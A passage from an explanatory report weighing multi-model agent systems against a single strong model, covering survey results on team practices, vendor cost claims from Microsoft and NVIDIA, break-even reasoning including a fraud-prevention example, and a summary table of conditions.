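Saving money on models mattered less to the teams than the case for splitting suggests. Seventeen of the 20 teams used proprietary models, typically the strongest available, and said that running them cost little compared with the experts whose time they saved. Half the teams combined several models. One did so to send simple subtasks to a cheaper model, but others needed a speech or chemistry model, or kept an old model running because an upgrade had broken their prompts. In the survey, 59% of systems used more than one model, though only 22 respondents answered that question.

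Fixed steps were much more common than free delegation. Sixteen of the 20 teams had defined the sequence of subtasks in advance, and 68% of surveyed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The teams chose these limits for reliability. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and collected the data between April and November 2025, so the percentages describe a group of early users at that time.

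Vendors make stronger claims for mixing models. Kobsik (2026), in *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier*, reports Microsoft's claim that its small security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on the CyberGym benchmark at half the cost. The small model ran inside MDASH, a system that combines several models and sends hard tasks to OpenAI's reasoning models, so the claim supports the mixed system but doesn't show what the small model can do alone.

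NVIDIA, which sells the hardware that such systems run on, makes a similar claim for NeMo Switchyard, software that chooses a model for each call. In *AI agents are changing how companies choose which AI model*, Shivam reports NVIDIA's claim that Switchyard matched frontier accuracy in internal benchmarks at about a third of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.8 alone. Shivam adds that a small model may fail several times before the system calls a stronger one, and that the cost of these attempts can cancel out the saving. The break-even rule for fallback applies here too, but with the cost of several failed attempts instead of one.

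### The conditions together

Meeting one condition well doesn't always make up for meeting another poorly. For example, high volume spreads the upkeep over more tasks and increases the total savings, but it also increases the number of undetected errors.

A company may also accept higher running costs for safety. Suppose a split system costs 5 cents more per task but keeps untrusted text away from a model that can send payments. If this prevents one $10,000 fraud in every 200,000 tasks, the company breaks even. Applying the same permissions to a single agent might prevent the fraud for less, so the company should price that option too.

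| Condition | Splitting is more likely to pay when | One strong model is more likely to be better when |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | The task takes hundreds of model calls or exceeds one model's context | The material fits in one context and needs only a few calls |
| Independence of parts | Each worker can answer from its own material, as in financial research | Each step depends on the last, as in PlanCraft, or distant passages affect each other |
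| Checkability | Software can detect most failures and trigger a fallback | Wrong results look like right ones |
| Volume | Savings per task, multiplied by the number of tasks, exceed the upkeep (about 18,600 contracts a month in the example) | The company handles a few hundred tasks a month |
| Deadline | The work runs in the background, or workers run in parallel and rarely fail | Somebody is waiting and the steps must run in sequence |
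| Damage from error | An undetected error costs little, or measurements show that splitting doesn't add any | One undetected error costs more than hundreds of tasks save |
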